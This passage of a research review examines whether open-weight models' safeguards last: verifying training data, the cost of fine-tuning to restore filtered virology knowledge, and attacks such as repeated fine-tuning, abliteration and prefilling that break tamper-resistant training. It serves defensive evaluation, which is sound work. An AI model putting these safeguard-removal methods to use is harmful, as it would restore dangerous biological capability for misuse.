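An auditor who has found the corpus clean still has to know that the released model came from it. Choi and colleagues call a solution to this problem a "Proof-of-Training-Data". In their protocol, the developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier tests whether they belong together:

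1. The developer computes a random seed from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. This seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document changes the order completely, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The verifier checks that each checkpoint shows fresh memorisation of the data that the developer says came just before it.
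3. The verifier retrains a few segments of the run, especially suspicious ones, and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The first two steps use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training run if the verifier checks 1 per cent of the data. Retraining segments takes additional computation.

How well this works for a filtering claim depends on what the developer is hiding. If a developer never ran the filter but handed over a filtered corpus, the model would have trained on undeclared documents throughout the run, and retraining a few randomly chosen segments would probably expose this. A developer who secretly kept a few thousand virology papers would probably go undetected, because Choi and colleagues say that their method misses modest additions within a small number of segments. The smallest addition in their main experiment was about 0.3 per cent of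 the training data, whereas the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks would make up about 0.006 per cent of their pretraining corpus.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the verifier has to see the developer's confidential data and code. Choi and colleagues call it an opening proposal and don't claim it is secure against every attack.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) collect the evidence during training instead. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and a fingerprint of the data used. It repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that they were genuine. Outsiders can search the resulting signed record for a particular text to confirm that the developer did not train on it. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the software almost always caught additions,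 removals and substitutions of data that were large enough to matter for poisoning a model (corrupting it through its training data). It increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent in the test with the largest model.

This method comes closest to what a rater needs, since a filtering claim means that certain texts were absent. But the record matches only exact text, so a paraphrase or translation of a listed paper would presumably go unnoticed. The practical version also assumes the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines. Because the software has to run during training, it can't check models that have already been released. The largest model tested was also only about one-sixtieth the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

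Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic form of proof of training, would remove the need to trust the developer or show anyone the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a design that would suit filtering claims well. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as a count of the documents a virology classifier would flag.

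The obstacle to proving how a model was trained is computing time. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. O'Brien and colleagues' training runs had about 131,000 steps, which would take almost four years to prove at that rate, and each step of a language model requires much more computation. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only the finished model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses. This is useful when the weights are secret, but anyone can calculate the loss of an open-weight model without a proof.

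Proofs for fine-tuning are more realistic. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small add-on to the model, so there is less to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs that fine-tuning followed a declared data policy. A developer could use them to show that fine-tuning did not restore what an earlier filter removed, but they would not cover pretraining.

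The chips could also keep the record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that would verify training data through fingerprints and, by accounting for all the computation, could confirm that certain operations never took place. It considers building on existing secure hardware feasible in the near term, but says that making the system resistant to determined cheats still requires research. A fingerprint doesn't reveal what a file contains, so somebody would still have to inspect the files, or run a trusted classifier on them, before the hardware record could support a claim about virology.

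### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used for training, even if they release the weights openly. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, such as Gemma 3.

The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers must list the main public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed or user data, and name the web domains that supplied the most text. For most companies, these are the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped. Developers must also describe in general terms how they respected copyright opt-outs and how they removed content illegal under EU law, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. They don't have to reveal trade secrets.

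A filter for dangerous biology would probably not show up in this summary. Most of what it removes is legal scientific writing, so the question about illegal content doesn't cover it. The list of domains wouldn't reveal it either, because a filter that deletes individual pages can leave almost every domain on the list. A rater should check the optional field for other information about data processing, where a developer may describe the filter, and treat any description there as another practice claim.

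## How much fine-tuning it takes to undo data filtering

Anyone who downloads a model can teach it virology, even if the developer removed virology from its training data. A rater who accepts that the data was filtered therefore also needs to know how much compute or money it would take to fine-tune the filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Measuring that level requires an unfiltered model that is otherwise identical, so the best measurements come from researchers who trained both versions themselves, at sizes they could afford.

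### Attacking a filtered language model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion, used for the annealing phase, included more scientific papers and instructions. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

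The "strong" version of the filter used only the keyword list. It removed every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of annealing documents. The "weak" version followed the same rule in pretraining, but in annealing it kept flagged documents that the classifier passed, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96 per cent.

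Strong and weak filtering produced similar results. On the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent, the strongly filtered one 24.4 and the weakly filtered one 26.8. Their averages on four general tests were 56.1, 55.5 and 57.9 per cent, respectively.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected, including the papers behind the test questions. The training material was therefore very well chosen for the attack. Each of the four runs went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs adjusted every weight, and two trained a small add-on. The longest earlier attack in the paper's survey of comparable studies lasted 3,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to the full 10,000 steps.

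The attack ran for 305 million tokens, but the experiment didn't measure how many tokens full recovery takes. Maiwald and colleagues blur this distinction when they say the experiment shows that recovery takes up to 305 million tokens. A rater should record the figure as the amount of fine-tuning the filtering withstood. Full recovery might take more tokens, or fewer with a better method, since O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could recover more capability from their models than theirs did.

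### Converting tokens into money

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about 13 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. NVIDIA's H100 processor can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. Maiwald and colleagues assume that fine-tuning achieves 34 per cent of that, a little below the 38 to 43 per cent that Meta reported for Llama 3. At that speed, the attack takes a little over 10 hours on one H100. At their assumed price of $4 an hour, it costs about $42.

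Maiwald and colleagues estimate from running time that reversing the filter costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported that the attacks took roughly 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs, estimate that a run adjusting every weight needs close to 10 processor-hours, and assume a price of $5 an hour. If each run had taken 17 hours, the cost would be $170, but the calculation from the number of operations fits their reading better. Either way, the attack costs far less than training a model. The computing contract for all of the study's pretraining runs was worth $476,000.

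O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. The University of Oxford (2025) was less cautious in its press release, which quoted Stephen Casper, one of the paper's lead authors, as saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is a reasonable summary of the attempts in the study, but it omits how much training they involved. A rater who recorded it as a durability claim would be assuming that the filter works against attacks nobody has tried.

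### Recovery cost and model size

Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery directly. They trained protein models with an existing design called ESM-2 at five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens. They also built four filters of increasing width:

- The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, 0.11 per cent of all sequences.
- The second removed those from families that infect any eukaryote, 0.26 per cent.
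- The third removed all viral proteins, 0.88 per cent.
- The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, 4.8 per cent in total.

The study then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins and counted a model as recovered once it matched its unfiltered counterpart. The table gives results for the widest filter. The loss figures are averages over all viral test proteins, and the recovery figures are for the slowest group to recover, mainly proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. I calculated the costs for the four smaller models from the study's assumptions about H100s.

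| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | below 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 35 million | 0.02 | below 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The last range is wide because the researchers tested the largest model's language modelling at only four points during fine-tuning. Its language modelling recovered between steps 3,000 and 5,000, or after 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens. Putting these token counts into the formula gives 14 to 24 exaFLOPs.

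Recovery was cheaper on the viruses that matter most for safety. At 650 million parameters, recovery on proteins from the listed dangerous pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. Performance on proteins from influenza A and from other human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first test, for $2 at most. Even at 3 billion parameters, restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins cost about $16 to $23. Fine-tuning also did little harm to performance on non-viral proteins, where the loss rose by at most 0.026 nats at 650 million parameters.

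The effect of filtering did not grow in proportion to the amount of data removed. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. This is another reason not to score a filter by the percentage of the corpus it deleted.

Researchers disagree about how recovery changes with scale. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens to recover, because filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. They had expected larger models to need fewer, since they learn more from each step. Every model had been pretrained on the same number of tokens, so the tokens needed for recovery also grew as a share of pretraining.

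*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters built on the older GPT-2 design. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the study also found that filtering harms larger models more, but its finding on the share of training tokens contradicted the one in protein models.

The disagreement may come partly from larger models having trained on more text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained four language models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw more text. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed. At every size, the filtered model needed 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens to match the unfiltered version. As a share of pretraining, this fell from about 0.006 per cent in the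 smallest model to 0.0005 per cent in the largest. If all four had trained on the same amount of text, the share would have stayed roughly flat.

The evidence that larger protein models need more fine-tuning is also weaker for the largest model. On the group of proteins that was slowest to recover, recovery took about 0.26 to 0.39 billion tokens at 150 million parameters and 0.92 to 1.05 billion at 650 million. The largest model took 0.79 to 1.31 billion, which overlaps with the range for the 650-million-parameter model, so the requirement could have levelled off. On predicting mutations, where the tests were more closely spaced, it does seem to have kept rising.

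### The attacker's data and skill

Maiwald and colleagues say their $50 estimate applies only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Some people who would want to misuse a model currently lack that skill.

O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main obstacle to undoing filtering. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so the team infers that good fine-tuning material could cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the cost of the computing, and require considerable expert help. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to assemble. They add that nobody understands well how an attack's success depends on the effort put into the dataset.

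I find this argument persuasive for a lone attacker starting from nothing, but less so for long-term protection. The papers in the WMDP collection came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and once one person assembles such a collection, others can copy it. The effort of collecting the data also depends on the subject, so a rater cannot add the same amount to every estimate of the work needed to undo filtering.

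The data needed to fine-tune biology models is often free. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting it out of their estimates because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Black, Hanke and colleagues, including Maiwald, also had access to the viral genomes left out of Evo 2. Their 2025 fine-tuning study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, shows that excluding those genomes did not stop outsiders from improving the model, but it does not give the cost of undoing the exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues fault the study for not including an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

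An attacker may not need the excluded data to recover part of the ability. In one test, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one still performed worse.

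A filter may also fail to keep out all the harmful knowledge. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post that Scale AI also published, Wei, Siegel and Henderson discuss research on models such as Evo 2. They conclude that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers despite the filter, and that common techniques can recover it. If so, part of the apparent relearning is the attacker extracting knowledge the model had already learned from the data that remained after filtering.

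The protein results are somewhat more encouraging for filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of 650-million-parameter models, performance fell mostly on those families. The models had mostly not generalized from the families they had seen to the missing ones. Maiwald and colleagues see this as encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on dangerous viruses, since an attacker who could not get the sequences would have trouble restoring the ability. Such restrictions do not help with sequences that are already public.

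### Putting the answer in the prompt

An attacker can also get round a filter without any fine-tuning by supplying the missing facts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' open-book exam showed. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers and also put the abstract in the prompt. This combined attack defeated every model they tested, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking. The 305-million-token result therefore applies to an attacker who only fine-tunes the model and then has it answer from memory. A durability claim should specify whether the testers also let the model look things up.

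How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the answer could also read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. That is true of a fact stated in one abstract, but it seems less true of a task that requires combining several papers or explaining them to a beginner. The open-book questions did not test such tasks, because each had one correct answer that a non-expert could easily find in the abstract.

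Filtering may also do little to stop behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was noticeably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or obliging from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts appear in only a few documents.

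If this is right, a rater should not use the biology results to support a claim about filtering "harmful content" in general. For example, the filter Google describes for Gemma 4, against "unwanted or unsafe utterances", is closer to the kind that did poorly in this test.

### Filtering tokens and suppressing the subject

Developers might make filtered knowledge harder to recover by changing how they filter. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biology article that mentions a treatment in passing can stay in the corpus without the medical part. Glarou and Jaggi, citing this work, write that the finer filter gives a better balance between removing the unwanted subject and keeping everything else. They also tested a version in which a placeholder replaced the medical tokens and the model did not learn to predict them.

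Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, adds a second step to document filtering. The model trains normally on a corpus from which they have removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens. Once every 50 steps, the method instead adjusts the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This is tamper-resistant training during pretraining, so a developer that says only that it filtered its data has not claimed to have used this training.

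The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered version.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required just over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. This ratio, the paper's main result, grew steadily with model size. The last row calls for some caution because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and heavier token filtering there than for the smaller models.

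The 20-fold increase amounts to only a few cents. Fine-tuning a 1.03-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than 40 seconds on an H100. On the assumptions used above, that costs around 4 cents, compared with a fifth of a cent for the model with document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms and that every method they tested failed within their attack budget. If the factor of 20 also applied to the $50 attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models, that attack would cost $1,000, but no experiment has shown that it applies.

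The difference between Glarou and Jaggi's 0.10 million tokens and the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack probably comes mostly from the endpoints they used. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a small, briefly trained model could predict medical prose as well as its equally small twin. A model can make much of that progress by picking up the style and common vocabulary of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer expert questions, and they reported the full length of the attack. A rater can't compare developers' token counts without knowing what each model could do at the end.

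The benefit of DETER also depended on the measure. In longer attacks on the two largest models, the suppressed model stayed worse at medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but by the end it was no worse than the model with token filtering. Suppression also somewhat worsened performance on other subjects. At 1.03 billion parameters, the loss on biology questions was 0.59 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for document filtering, and the loss on general questions was 0.16 nats above it, compared with 0.03.

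### Models of commercial size

None of these experiments compares filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier-size model. The largest models compared this way had 6.9 billion parameters, about one-seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b but had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so that test does not show how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering at that size either.

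The formula at least shows how much the disagreement about scale affects the estimated cost. For a hypothetical model of 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the computing would cost roughly $2,000 if recovery took 1 billion tokens, about as many as the largest protein models needed. If recovery instead took 0.3 per cent of pretraining, about the share those same models needed, it would require 30 billion tokens and cost about $60,000. Both figures would be lower for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. I would not give a developer credit for the higher figure without a test on its own model.

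Model size is one gap in this evidence, and another is that nobody tested O'Brien and colleagues' models on long tasks with tools, which is how people increasingly use commercial models. The tests measured proxies for danger, such as multiple-choice biology questions, medical text and predictions about proteins. Maiwald and colleagues warn that no benchmark yet converts a change in their measures into a level of biological risk. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they pretrained only one model per setting, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

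All of these attackers started with a suitable dataset. No study here gave someone a filtered model without any data and recorded how much time and money they spent finding the material and restoring the missing knowledge. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about the price of good data, obtaining it accounts for most of the cost.

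## How tamper-resistant training has fared under attack

Data filtering has to happen before pretraining. A developer whose model has already learned the dangerous material, or who wants the released model to keep refusing harmful requests, has to add a safeguard later. Tamper-resistant training aims to make that safeguard last. Researchers published several such methods in 2024 and reported good results, but when others attacked them, mostly with ordinary fine-tuning, the safeguards usually failed.

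Nearly all of this evidence comes from research models of up to about 8 billion parameters. None of the developers' reports that Casper and colleagues reviewed mentions tamper-resistant training, so for now a rater will mostly find these methods in academic papers.

### Four methods from 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The main version, which protects against the recovery of weapons-related knowledge, begins with unlearning. The developer trains the model so that texts on the unwanted subject produce activations resembling random noise, while other texts produce roughly the same activations as before.

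The next stage rehearses the attack. In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material for several steps and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the training minimises

loss = average of *H*(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ × *R*(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. *H* measures the harmfulness of the attacked model, *R* measures the damage to its ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much importance the developer gives to avoiding that damage. The average covers only the attacks that the developer chose to simulate. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of attacks.

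Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes the model's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer, to try to leave a later attacker nothing useful to build on. It does this without simulating attacks during training. Circuit breaking also scrambles the activations that accompany harmful content. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, and trains the model to behave safely anyway.

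Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR withstood fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. After testing it against 28 attacks, they concluded that it was the first method to prove robust under such testing. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. It also warned that an attacker could break the safeguard with a high learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger.

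Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training became known mainly for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, describe both as state of the art at resisting them among open-weight models. But a model that resists jailbreaks can still comply once someone changes its weights.

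### Repeating the same attack

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the RepNoise and TAR models that the methods' inventors had released. They chose these methods because the RepNoise and TAR papers stated clearly which attacks the safeguard should withstand, and they kept their own attacks within those limits.

The original RepNoise test presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the inventors' code and settings but shuffled the examples. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). At two of the learning rates from the original paper, the most successful of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the same Llama 2 model without RepNoise.

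They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, to about 45 per cent. In the repeat runs, each attack's highest score was above 60 per cent, close to that of the original Llama 3 model. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine, but running each attack only once had made the safeguard look much stronger than it was.

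The arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. If an attack works in a share *p* of runs, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attacker needs to succeed only once. An attack that works 40 per cent of the time will probably fail in a single test, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

### Changing small details

Qi and colleagues also replaced the inventors' fine-tuning programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. With the same settings, the attacks on both safeguards became more reliable, and RepNoise worked no better than no defence.

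Qi and colleagues found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first few steps of fine-tuning changed the model so much that it broke down before it could relearn anything. They suspected that the safeguard depended on this instability. When they adjusted the settings to make the early changes smaller, the attack consistently restored most of the model's score.

Even the format of the questions affected the result. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, no better than chance. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answers from the model's full replies, the score rose above 45 per cent without any tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues separately found that biology texts had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and released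 a corrected version without this weakness.

However, the corrected model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 5 per cent, against 74 per cent for the original Llama 3 model. It also complied more often than the original with other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the new training had weakened the effect of the earlier refusal training.

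Qi and colleagues largely undid both safeguards without using harmful data. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its WMDP-Bio score after fine-tuning on texts about knowledge that its training was meant to preserve. The knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights, so Qi and colleagues advise researchers to be careful about calling such methods "unlearning".

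### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che and colleagues compared more methods, using eight kinds of unlearning to suppress biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then trying 11 attacks on the results. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the weights or activations. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and five of the methods, and a score out of 10 for conversation quality before any attack. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes activations towards random values, as the first stage of TAR does.

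| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning. The best prompt attack on circuit breaking raised the model's score by two points and the best tampering attack raised it by 40, so a developer who had tested only with prompts would have thought the safeguard excellent.

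Che and colleagues found that three factors explained 89 per cent of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked. The most important factor separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers from the other nine. These two were generally stronger than the prompt attacks, so a developer can use them to make a cautious estimate of how a model would respond to new prompts. A model's resistance to prompt attacks doesn't show that it would resist fine-tuning.

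TAR seems to be the exception in the table, but with a conversation score of 1.2 the model could barely write fluently. The 36 per cent may also partly reflect the attacks used, because Qi and colleagues got the released TAR model above 60 per cent with 1,000-step attacks. Che and colleagues trained most of these models themselves, on no more than 1,600 biology texts each, and with longer or better-tuned training the models might have resisted the attacks for longer.

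### Thousands of examples and hundreds of steps

Summarising the wider literature, Casper and colleagues write that papers proposing a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other people attack, the best defences last only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens.

This comparison counts fine-tuning steps on one side and examples on the other. One step usually processes a batch of examples, and the attacks on TAR used batches of 32 or 64. At those sizes, 300 steps would cover 9,600 to 19,200 examples, which is about as many as the inventors claim. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with "steps" on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

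Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR could resist 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but Qi and colleagues broke the safeguard in 1,000. Casper and colleagues add that methods that survive longer fine-tuning tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, as TAR did.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put many models and defences through the same tests. The main comparison covers 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine attacks:

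- Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful requests and answers. One of them uses French translations, and three also train the model to respond to a particular style of jailbreak.
- Two attacks fine-tune on harmless text from books, to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident.
- One attack leaves the weights alone and optimises the numerical form of the prompt inside the model.

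For each combination of a model and a fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Many earlier tests relied on a single guess at good settings. A similar search for the attack on the prompt's numerical form would have taken too much computation, so Hossain and colleagues ran that attack with settings from an earlier paper.

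They scored the results with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests and a method for grading the answers. A language model acts as the judge. It decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score for each answer is

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive answer scores 1. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10 per cent of requests, with average ratings of 4.82 and 4.75, which works out at roughly 0.85.

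This score does not measure whether the answer is correct, so an attack could raise it by making the model agree to everything, even if the model lost most of its knowledge. In one unrestricted attack, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only the settings that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 per cent. The limit is relative, so a model that started at 45 per cent could fall to 40.5.

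All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defence built in. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. The table summarises the results against full-strength attacks. TAR and CRL were in both sets of tests, and the table covers only their released versions.

| Defence | What the training does | Result |
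|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Scrambles activations on harmful content | Refused about as rarely as the undefended model |
| Latent adversarial training | Trains the model under disturbed activations | Refused about as rarely as the undefended model |
| ReFAT | Rehearses the removal of refusals | Refused about as rarely as the undefended model |
| CRL | Groups the activations for harmful prompts together | Worst case 0.87, against 0.88 undefended |
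| TAR | Rehearses fine-tuning attacks | Worst case 0.76 |
| Booster | Reduces what one harmful step achieves | Average within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
| RSN-Tune | Trains the neurons most involved in safety | Average within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
| SDD | Makes harmful fine-tuning degrade the model | Average within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
| CTRL | Curates the safety training data | Average at least 0.70 on Llama 3 |
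| T-Vaccine | Disturbs selected layers during training | Average at least 0.70 on Llama 3 |

TAR did best, and its model still refused 38 per cent of harmful requests after the malicious attacks. But even before any attack, the model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against about 45 for the undefended model. Counting correct answers given in the wrong format raised the score only to 24 per cent. The limit on lost ability didn't account for this earlier loss, because it compared each attacked model with the same model before the attack. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut Llama 3's MMLU-Pro score even further, to between 7 and 9 per cent.

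The size of TAR's benefit also depends on which model grades the answers. When Hossain and colleagues used a different grader, TAR's average after the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, a much bigger improvement than in the main results. But when they themselves applied TAR to the three models, it lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

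Smaller-scale tests suggest that size does not protect a model. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, each slightly higher than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

### Attacks without any fine-tuning

An attacker may not need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known techniques: abliteration, which removes the direction in the activations that produces refusals, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

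Abliteration and prefilling were tested on the version of TAR that protects refusals, and on a 2025 method called SEAM. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in the direction that most improves its performance on the new text. SEAM trains the model so that the direction for harmful text points away from the direction for harmless text, so an attacker who makes the model better at one makes it worse at the other. Abliteration and prefilling involve no further training, so they never trigger that damage.

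Kuo and colleagues report that the attacks raised the success rate against the defended models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. Abliteration accounts for most of this increase. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised SEAM's share of harmful answers from 2 to 73 per cent on one set of requests and from 0 to 96 per cent on another. TAR's share rose from 5 to 26 per cent and from 4 to 62 per cent on the same two sets. With prefilling alone, the share never exceeded 13 per cent on either set.

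Before any attack, TAR gave harmful answers to 29 per cent of requests in a third set, so "below 10 per cent" does not hold there. Kuo and colleagues give two different figures for TAR on that set after abliteration, 33 and 77 per cent.

The other complication is that Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of abliteration and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. A single variant chosen at random succeeded against SEAM only 4 or 5 per cent of the time. But an attacker can find effective variants quickly. Ten variants that the researchers selected in advance, using other requests, achieved on average 85 per cent of the success rate of the full set.

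They propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which borrows TAR's idea of rehearsing the attack during training. The training program abliterates a copy of the model at the layer where this does the most harm, then adjusts the original so that the abliterated copy becomes worse at producing harmful text. A developer can use ART alone or add it to another defence.

On a small Gemma 3 model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 per cent, but the model also began refusing 11 per cent of harmless requests. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART reduced the rate from 99 to 65 per cent, but fine-tuning attacks worked as well as before. When ART was combined with TAR, the success rates were 67 per cent for abliteration and 43 per cent for fine-tuning, the lowest fine-tuning rate of any defence in the comparison.

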